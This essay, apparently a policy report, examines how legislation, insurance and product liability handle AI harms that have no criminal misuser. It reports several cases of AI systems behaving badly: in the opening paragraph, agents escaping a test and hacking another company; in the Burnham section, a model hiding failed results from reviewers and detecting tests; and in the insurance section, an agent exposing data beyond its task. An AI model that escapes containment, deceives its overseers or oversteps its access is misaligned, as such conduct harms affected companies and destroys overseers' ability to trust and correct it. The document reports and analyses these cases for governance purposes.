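Some harms have no misuser to punish. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Nobody had deployed those agents to customers. A law on harmful uses could cover this case by counting the test as a use, but it would then in effect be regulating development.

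Regulating uses of AI, as Andreessen Horowitz favors, can address more than criminal misuse. A bank that relies on a biased model to refuse loans breaks discrimination law even if it doesn't mean to, and a use-based law can apply to it. Such laws offer a real remedy for system failure and cover the everyday harms that Senate Bill 1047 ignored. But the bank pays, while the developer, usually the only party able to repair the model, may not.

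Newsom's objection about risky settings works for loan decisions, where the setting creates the danger, but not for weapons, because someone can ask for help with a virus through the same chat window that other people use for recipes. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It still regulates developers, but mainly through disclosure.

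### What could stop a model in America

By 2026 Congress was arguing less about whether to regulate development and more about who should be able to stop a model. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which led to the FRONTIER Act in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with state laws.

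The draft is about catastrophic risk, meaning certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from the most powerful models. The definition largely follows the state laws. California's requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things, only the first of which requires a human wrongdoer: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

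The threshold excludes nearly everything in the incident databases. The wholesaler's $48,000 loss would have to be about 21,000 times larger to reach $1 billion in one incident. The federal draft drops the words "single incident", so in principle many smaller losses could be combined to reach the threshold, although it isn't obvious how a court would add them.

The federal draft's incident-reporting rules are narrower than California's in one respect. California counts it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The federal draft leaves deception out. This favours the misuse account in a small but practical way, because developers would have to report other serious incidents to the government but perhaps not a model's deception.

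The draft would also write the distinction between use and development into law, though not in the way Andreessen Horowitz wants. It would bar states from regulating the development of models for three years, but they could still regulate how people offer and use them. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the two can be kept separate. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but if complying means retraining the chatbot, a developer could argue that the state is regulating development.

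To stop a model, the June draft provided for fines of up to $1 million a day and let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a risk before blocking it, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026)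 reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the bill would not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The leaked draft covers system failure as well as misuse. Hashim, who dislikes most of it, credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on containment failure, when a model gets out of its test environment, and on AI that does AI research. Anthropic thus listed system failure among the dangers but made it hard for the government to act on any of them. State legislatures and courts would also lose the power to suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

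Involving a court makes it harder for a government to block a model just to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim thinks a capricious administration had targeted Anthropic. But a court that has to start from scratch will be slow. To show that a model might escape its developer's control, the government's lawyers would need expert testimony about its behaviour in tests, and the developer would probably have better-informed experts. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

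### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was relying on a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute's director and research director wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee it.

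The letter also included test results showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had hidden failed results from reviewers and that it suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. If a model can tell a test from real work, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. These findings don't involve criminals, although they came from the body that Kyle had renamed to sound more like a defence against them.

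Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain presides over it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. The first three are about AI systems and their developers: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check the developers' work. Misuse appears only in the fourth, on AI as a force for good, which includes keeping it "out of the hands of bad actors".

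The two concerns are harder to separate than the list suggests. The AI Security Institute is most worried that companies are handing more and more AI research to AI. Its *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that this could give AI the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological weapons sooner, leave less time to develop safeguards, and reduce the number of people involved in building each new model. Slower or better-supervised development would help with both misuse and model failure.

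Burnham's domestic measures still focus more on attackers than on AI failures. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack. His office was more cautious, saying that the attack's speed and nature suggested this, and nobody had yet identified the attackers. Burnham also said that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). He may be right, but security companies have struggled to count such attacks reliably.

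His government has put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It is also passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services such as water and energy to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would impose tougher fines for poor security.

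Britain has no bill yet covering the models themselves. Burnham has asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent tests. The compact depends on other governments, including Trump's, and he has dismissed the need for international guardrails. So the binding duties in Britain will fall first on organisations that might be attacked, while the companies that build the models get requests. The Department for Work and Pensions may face neither, because the government has promised only to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services.

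## What insurers cover and what they exclude

A business that can't repair an AI system, or make its supplier repair it, can still try to insure against the damage. The insurer pays only if the policy's coverage trigger occurs. This is an event such as a break-in, a fraudulent payment instruction or a lawsuit by an injured customer. The cause of a loss therefore affects which policy applies, and sometimes whether any does.

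Four kinds of policy matter most for AI.

| Policy | Usual trigger | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A break-in, data breach, outage or fraud of a listed kind | Criminals steal data through a company's AI agent |
| Commercial general liability | A claim that the business injured someone, damaged property or, for example, defamed a competitor | A customer is hurt after following a chatbot's advice |
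| Technology errors and omissions | A client's claim that a technology product or service was faulty | A payment agent sends a client's money to the wrong firm |
| Directors' and officers' liability | A claim against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about AI |

The furniture wholesaler's $48,000 could fall under two of these. The wholesaler might claim for fraud on its own cyber policy, or it might sue the vendor over the agent's design, and the vendor would then claim on its technology errors insurance. The law firm Fenwick calls this "classification risk" in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, because cover can depend more on how a claimant pleads the case than on what the technology did.

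The vendor may still have to pay even if the loss is called a fraud. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's right to sue anyone else who was responsible, so the wholesaler's insurer could sue the vendor. It might not do so over $48,000, and the vendor's contract may limit how much the vendor owes.

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. Insurers use the term "silent AI" for losses that an older policy may cover only because it neither mentions nor excludes them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts how insurers had the same problem with hacking about 20 years ago and dealt with it by excluding cyber losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance. They are now doing something similar with AI, but faster. Some add affirmative cover, which names an AI-related loss and promises to pay for it, while others add exclusions.

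### Old crimes with a new tool

Cyber insurers have had little trouble covering AI-enabled crime, because fraud committed with AI is still fraud. Coalition, an American cyber insurer that also sells security tools, introduced an AI endorsement (an amendment to a policy) in March 2024. According to Coalition (2024), the endorsement extended coverage for funds transfer fraud to false instructions sent by deepfake or any other AI technology. It also expanded the definition of a security failure to include an "AI security event", in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail.

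Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) separates AI as a vector, the route by which a threat arrives, from AI as a peril, the cause of the loss. In a deepfake scam, AI is the vector and the peril is fraud, which the policy already covered. AI is the peril when an agent accidentally deletes a database.

Coalition says on a sales page that its coverage is built for both, but it states at the bottom that it doesn't guarantee the page's information is accurate or complete. The page lists four AI-driven claims that Coalition would cover, and the deleted database isn't one of them. The four are a payment made after a faked call, a defamatory post, a chatbot that shares data wrongly and an outage at an AI customer service tool.

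Other insurers reason similarly about crime. QBE calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, also thinks AI mostly amplifies cyber risks the industry already knows (Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026)).

This is sensible underwriting because an insurer with years of claims for fake invoices has some idea what more convincing ones will cost, but it has no such record for an agent that makes an expensive decision by itself.

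Insurers limit cover for some kinds of misuse. QBE caps its cover for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model and run up the company's bill. Life Insurance International reports that a cyber policy worth up to $5 million would pay only about $250,000 for it. QBE says it still fully covers an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident.

### Losses without a break-in

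Cases without an intruder are harder for cyber insurers. In one example from Claims Journal, a company gives an AI agent access to its network to find and fix security flaws. The agent exploits a flaw instead, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data.

A cyber policy would very probably pay if a criminal used a stolen password to expose data. It might not pay if an AI agent exposed the same data while using a valid password and acting within its permissions, even though the cost of notifying customers could be the same. Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) points out that the agent's authorized access could decide whether the event counts as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access" under the policy.

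Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that some insurers may treat it as a non-cyber event when an AI agent works as designed but makes a costly decision.

A company with a doubtful claim therefore has a financial reason to look for an intruder. No published claims data show that companies exaggerate the attacker's part, and insurers employ investigators who would challenge them if they did. Still, the misuse account could spread this way even if no one is trying to protect a developer.

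Poor records make it harder to tell the two apart. The actuary James Li, in *The new liability surface of AI agents*, names a thin audit trail and behaviour that varies from run to run as the central problems in pricing insurance for agents. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) lists three things a company needs to establish after a loss through its own AI system:

- what the system had permission to do
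- what it actually did, reconstructed from stored evidence
- which of the company's policies covers that loss

If any of these is missing, the company may have to bear a loss it did not know was uninsured. A company that keeps good logs is more likely to be paid, whether an attacker or the agent caused the loss.

### What the exclusions remove

American insurers often build their policies from standard forms by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes each one:

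- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. "Responses" is broad. Lyons gives the example of a production-line vision system that wrongly passes a batch of defective goods. Most engineers wouldn't call that system generative AI, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

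The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), if a builder uses AI only for one estimate and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, however small a part AI played.

W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, went further in 2025 with what it called an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full wording, which lists promises made by a chatbot, poor staff training on AI, and statements to investors about AI among the things excluded.

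Berkley also excludes some claims that arise from misuse, namely those over a policyholder's failure to detect content that a third party made with AI. If a criminal fools a company with a deepfake and shareholders sue the directors for weak controls, Berkley could refuse to pay, even if nobody at the company used AI.

It isn't clear how many businesses have these exclusions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The records cover forms that insurers have told state regulators they may use, and an insurer that files in many states appears many times. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, wrongly describes such records as policies, but the article does establish that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and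 Berkley had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April.

Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The co-founder of Testudo, a firm that sells replacement cover, had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately. Competition may deter some insurers, since a customer who uses AI everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Some British insurers are writing AI into their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent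 AI' In Policy Updates*.

### A faked voice and a chatbot's bad advice

Two losses show how these policies work together. In the first, which is Coalition's own example, an employee wires $100,000 to a criminal who used AI to imitate the finance chief's voice.

The second example is invented. A shop that sells cleaning products has a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can add descaler to bleach, and the chatbot says yes. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and she spends a week in hospital. She sues the shop, which faces $250,000 in damages and $90,000 in legal costs. Nobody attacked the chatbot, and the customer didn't break any rules.

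| Policy | The faked voice | The chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, with Coalition's fraud wording | Pays, up to the policy's limit | Probably doesn't pay, since no security event occurred and many cyber policies leave out bodily injury |
| General liability, no AI exclusion | Doesn't pay, because the firm lost its own money | Probably defends the shop and pays |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Doesn't pay | Probably refuses |
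| General liability with CG 40 48 | Doesn't pay | Probably pays, because the form leaves injury cover alone |
| Directors' liability with Berkley's exclusion | Probably refuses if shareholders sue over weak controls | Probably refuses if shareholders sue over the chatbot |

The firm that lost money to a criminal probably gets most of it back. With the CG 40 47 exclusion on its policy, the shop could have to pay $340,000 itself. Before January 2026, its policy would probably have covered the loss without mentioning AI, and the shop may not have noticed the change at renewal.

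Neither result is certain. Coverage under another insurer's crime policy might depend on whether a synthetic voice counts as a "direct" communication. Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly, and ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that mixes AI claims with others. If the shop's customer also alleged that the descaler had no warning label, the insurer could have to cover the shop's $90,000 in legal costs, even if the shop had to pay the damages itself. No leading case has yet tested the new forms.

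Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer at Holland & Knight, asked whether an injury caused by an AI program falls under general liability or cyber insurance, and said some losses fit neither policy well (Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*).

Coverage is less clear in the wholesaler's case than in the faked-voice case. Coalition describes a tricked employee, but the wholesaler's agent paid the false invoice and no employee read it. A policy that covers instructions to "an employee" might not cover instructions to software. And if the supplier's invoice had been genuine and the agent had paid the wrong account, fraud cover would not have applied because there would have been no fraud.

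### A count of what insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of this market. It pairs 55 AI threats, from deepfake fraud to biased decisions, with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged what insurers said about it in their public materials.

In 969 combinations they found no public position, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat. The other 461 divide as follows:

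| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the product expressly covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent: cover depends on disputed wording | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7% figure reflects what insurers advertise more than what their policies cover. Leung and colleagues coded hallucination as covered if a product page included a phrase such as "covers AI hallucination", regardless of the contract wording. They used product pages because outsiders can check them but can seldom see signed policies. They call the figure an upper bound and say that judging by contract wording would give a substantially smaller share.

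The choice of products also raises the affirmative share. Of the 26 items, 14 are AI products or endorsements that insurers present as cover, and only six are exclusions. Each combination counts once, so a promise from a start-up with a few customers counts as much as a standard exclusion that any American insurer could attach to its policies.

They were also cautious about Verisk's forms and coded only three threats as excluded, although they expect the forms to exclude many more in practice. For one of Berkley's exclusions they coded 39. If they had also coded 39 for Verisk, and none of the extra 36 combinations had a position before, the affirmative share would fall to 49% and the excluded share would rise to 26%. The figures are good evidence that insurers are adding both cover and exclusions, but a poor guide to how likely a customer is to be paid.

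A companion paper by the same group compared the threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products affirmatively covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the records contained no incidents of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The press misses slow failures like drift, so the lack of reported incidents doesn't mean that none occurred. Still, the comparison shows insurers selling cover for system failure where incident records would have given them more reason to cover crime.

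### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers can absorb many separate losses because those losses rarely come all at once. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause many losses at the same time.

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 business customers, each paying $1,200 a year for cover against a $100,000 AI error. Each customer has a 1% chance of such an error in any year. The insurer collects $12 million a year in premiums and pays out, on average, $10 million a year in claims.

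If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and a year with more than 130 would be very rare. If instead all 10,000 customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes it fail for everyone, the average annual cost is still $10 million. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the other year the insurer owes $1 billion, which is 83 years of premiums.

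Real customers fall between these extremes, but the market is concentrated enough to worry insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of the deployments of the large models on which other firms build. The lead author's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance, and the co-authors include people from QBE, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Co-author Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a mistake by an AI provider.

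One model's failure could cause losses for customers in many places at once, so insurers may not be able to limit their exposure by selling policies in different regions, as they do for hurricanes. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses from a model provider's failure. They considered bonds that would pass such losses to investors, but nobody has agreed on what event should trigger a payout. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to offer far more AI cover, advise them to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider for now.

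Many insurers have prepared to stop covering AI error while continuing to cover AI-enabled fraud. Because insurers have to pay when they misjudge a risk, this is strong evidence that the industry does not see AI harm as essentially a matter of bad actors. Insurers evidently think AI systems can fail on a large scale.

Correlation explains only part of the insurers' retreat. An attacker who finds a weakness in a popular model could also harm thousands of companies at once, and a faulty update to ordinary software can too, as CrowdStrike's did. CG 40 47 excludes far more than shared failures. It would exclude the cleaning shop's single bad answer, which affects one customer. An insurer worried only about a fault at a model provider could exclude that event or cap its total payout for it. Fenwick lists other reasons for the retreat, including that AI systems are opaque and losses are hard to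 model. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, also names large average losses and customers who know more about the risk than the insurer does.

Insurers avoid covering catastrophic losses, whether they come from attacks or failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure among the usual exclusions. The distinction between misuse and failure therefore matters most for ordinary losses the size of the wholesaler's or the shop's.

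### Insurance against AI mistakes

Businesses can buy specialist cover for system failure. With Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, a company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee if the system falls short. The price depends on how much the customers use the system, and each guarantee has a limit, which helps Munich Re control its total exposure. Poor performance is enough to trigger the cover, so nobody has to find an attacker.

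Newer products look more like ordinary liability insurance. Armilla launched one with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer in April 2025 and had raised its limit to $25 million by January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million for failures by AI agents. Testudo's announced terms include injuries to people who relied on an AI system's output, so they would suit the shop with the chatbot. Insurers are also adding AI to older kinds of policy. CFC added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

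Standalone AI policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A small shop could plausibly afford the cheapest policy but might not know it needs one.

Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold through the ordinary state-regulated market, had yet filled the gap left by the exclusions. Several of the specialist products offered as replacements are surplus-lines policies, which generally give customers less protection if the insurer fails.

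### What underwriters ask for in return

An insurer that covers a loss has a reason to prevent it, and can make precautions a condition of cover. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for insurance agents, told Andrews that he was starting to see insurers look for several:

- stronger identity checks and call-backs against deepfake fraud
- human review of messages that staff write to clients with AI
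- limits on putting sensitive data into public language models
- logs and audits of what AI systems produce

He added that he couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive test for cover.

Call-backs are a good fix. One would have saved the $100,000 in Coalition's example, however realistic the voice, and the wholesaler's $48,000 too. They are also better than trying to stop criminals from copying a voice. Daniel Woods of Coalition says a faker needs only about ten seconds of footage, and most companies can't keep their leaders out of public view.

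But the business that deploys or uses AI has to do nearly everything on this list. A shop can have someone review its chatbot's answers, but it can't retrain the model behind them. Testudo said it would not initially insure developers, or firms that customise large models, because technology errors policies already covered them. It also promised customers that there would be no "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the policy easier to buy, but Testudo may learn little about the chatbot it is insuring.

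AIUC does more by tying its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. An audit of the wholesaler's payment agent could check whether a single email is enough to change a supplier's bank details, and the vendor could then fix the agent for every customer. A company that writes the standard, certifies products and sells the insurance has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when more products pass. But it also loses reputation, and perhaps money, when certified agents cause expensive claims, which gives it a reason to keep the standard strict.

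Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the risk that remains (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Its monitoring resembles the security companies' products, with the useful difference that Harbor would lose money when the monitoring missed something.

An exclusion removes this pressure, because an underwriter who won't pay for a chatbot's mistakes has no reason to ask how the shop tests it. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* therefore argues that insurers should demand precautions, as they do for cyber risk, instead of excluding AI. A shop that has read its policy and can judge a chatbot's quality has more reason to be careful when it is uninsured, because it bears the whole loss. Many small businesses, however, have not read their policies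 and cannot make that judgment.

There is no good evidence yet that underwriters' demands make AI systems safer. Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any of the specialist AI insurance products. Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years, and Munich Re doesn't publish separate figures for aiSure.

Supporters point to older industries. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project, which studied malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. They say the project's findings contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. But monitoring equipment also improved greatly in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from studying claims. AI also differs from a lamp that has passed an electrical test, because a developer may update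 a model the week after an audit, so Trout and colleagues propose continuous assessment.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, but it is less encouraging. Insurers have sent customers long security questionnaires for years, yet the Geneva Association still finds gaps in many companies' basic security (Musselwhite (2026), in *Geneva Association flags persistent gaps in cyber hygiene and insurance adoption*). The median yearly loss from a security breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. Companies now keep far more of their business online, so losses might have risen even faster without the questionnaires.

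Comparing audited AI agents with unaudited ones wouldn't show whether audits reduce losses either. Careful vendors are more likely to volunteer for an audit, so their agents would probably cause fewer losses even without one. An insurer could get a better answer by offering free audits to a random half of its applicants and comparing the two groups' claims a few years later.

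## The misuse defence in court

When no insurance policy pays, or when an injured person wants more than money, the dispute may go to court. A company that blames a user in court has to produce evidence, and the other side's lawyers can demand its internal records. A lawsuit is therefore one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a firm knew about a risk.

### Four steps in a product liability case

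American product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. An injured person can claim negligence, which means proving that the company was careless, or strict liability, under which a company pays for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. A strict liability claim about a design usually raises four questions:

1. Is it a product? Strict liability covers goods. The *Restatement*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, says that services are not products.
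2. Was the design defective? A design defect is a fault in how a product was designed, present in every unit sold. California has two tests, and failing either is enough. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Many other states ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design.
3. Did the defect cause the harm? In California it must have been a substantial factor, though it need not have been the only one.
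4. Was the use foreseeable? A maker is responsible for the uses it intended and for others it could reasonably expect, which can include uses it has forbidden.

In an earlier invented example, a shop's chatbot told a customer she could mix descaler with bleach. She could easily answer the last question, since people will obviously ask a cleaning shop about bleach. The second is harder because a chatbot's answers vary. She would have to find a fault in the design behind the bad answer, such as the lack of a fixed rule about dangerous mixtures. The furniture wholesaler, whose loss was purely financial, probably couldn't use product liability, because most states limit it to injuries and damage to other property. It would have to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

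Misuse can defeat a claim, reduce the damages or make no difference. Under California's standard jury instructions, it defeats a claim only if the maker proves that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the use was foreseeable but careless, the user's share of the blame reduces the damages. If it was foreseeable and the user wasn't at fault, the defence fails.

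### Crashes that nobody intends

The best-known ruling on foreseeable misuse concerns a car crash in Michigan in February 1964. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when it collided head-on with another vehicle, and the impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. Larsen claimed that the Corvair's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

General Motors replied that it had no duty to design cars for collisions, because nobody buys a car in order to collide. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument in 1966, but the Eighth Circuit rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The judges agreed that cars aren't made to crash, but they called collisions a "frequent and inevitable contingency of normal automobile use". General Motors therefore had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in collisions. The ruling let Larsen take his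 case to trial but didn't find the Corvair defective.

The same reasoning causes trouble for a developer who relies on its usage policy, because a written ban on fraud is evidence that the developer expected someone to try it.

The judges also limited carmakers' liability to the injuries a car's design added to those the collision would have caused anyway. They did not require a crash-proof car. The limit could help AI developers too, because a chatbot may have added little to the harm if it gave a criminal only what an ordinary web search would have supplied.

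### What 60% of the blame costs

Comparative fault divides damages between the parties according to their share of the blame. Suppose the shop's customer suffers permanent lung damage and sues the company that built the chatbot. The jury values her losses at $10 million. It assigns 40% of the blame to the company and 60% to her, because the descaler's label warned against mixing it with bleach.

| Rule | What she receives | What she bears |
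|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, as in California | 40% of $10 million = $4 million | $6 million |
| No damages for a plaintiff more than 50% at fault, as in Texas and, since 2023, Florida | Nothing | $10 million |
| Misuse that was unforeseeable and the sole cause, in either kind of state | Nothing | $10 million |

Under the Texas rule, the customer would receive $5 million if the jury put 50% of the blame on her, but nothing if it put 51% on her. In California, that extra percentage point would cost her $100,000. A defendant in Texas therefore has much more to gain from evidence that the user was careless, even if everyone agrees that the design was bad.

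Suppose the gas drifts next door and causes the same $10 million injury to a neighbour who has never used the chatbot. The 50% bar can't affect him because none of the blame is his, but he may still not collect the full amount. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company pays its 40%, or $4 million, and the neighbour has to collect the other $6 million from the customer, who probably doesn't have it. In California, the company may have to pay all of the neighbour's medical bills and lost earnings, plus its own share of his pain and suffering. If the bills and lost earnings come to $3 million and the pain and suffering to $7 million, the company could owe $3 million + 40% × $7 million = $5.8 million.

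### A jury divides the blame for a Tesla crash

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash between a careless driver and the maker of his car. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), recounts the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

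Tesla said the driver, McGee, was solely at fault, and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. This argument didn't require them to show that McGee had been careful.

The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

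The jury accepted much of Tesla's account of the driver, which reduced the company's share of the compensation by about $86 million. But punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so McGee's 67% share of the blame did not reduce them, and they make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. It is unclear from Ifeng's report whether the proposed limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation or on the victims' full losses. Three times Tesla's share is about $129 million, which would save the company $71 million. Three times the full losses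 is about $387 million, more than the jury awarded, so that limit wouldn't help Tesla.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Unlike a car, a chatbot may not count as a product. In court filings OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges agree, people who sue OpenAI cannot rely on strict liability, though they can still try to prove negligence.

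The leading ruling so far went against a developer. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

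Under this approach, a complaint that an app doesn't check its users' ages concerns the product, while a complaint that a character expressed a repugnant opinion concerns ideas. Many cases will fall in between, because a chatbot's design is visible mainly in what it writes. If a developer trains a model to agree with its users and the model agrees with something terrible, a lawyer can describe the answer as a product defect or as expression.

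The distinction also matters because the American constitution protects speech. The judge said only that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's outputs were speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, goes further and summarises the ruling as holding that they are not protected speech. The ruling also left Google and Character's two founders in the case.

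Character and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. A California court can follow that reasoning but doesn't have to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

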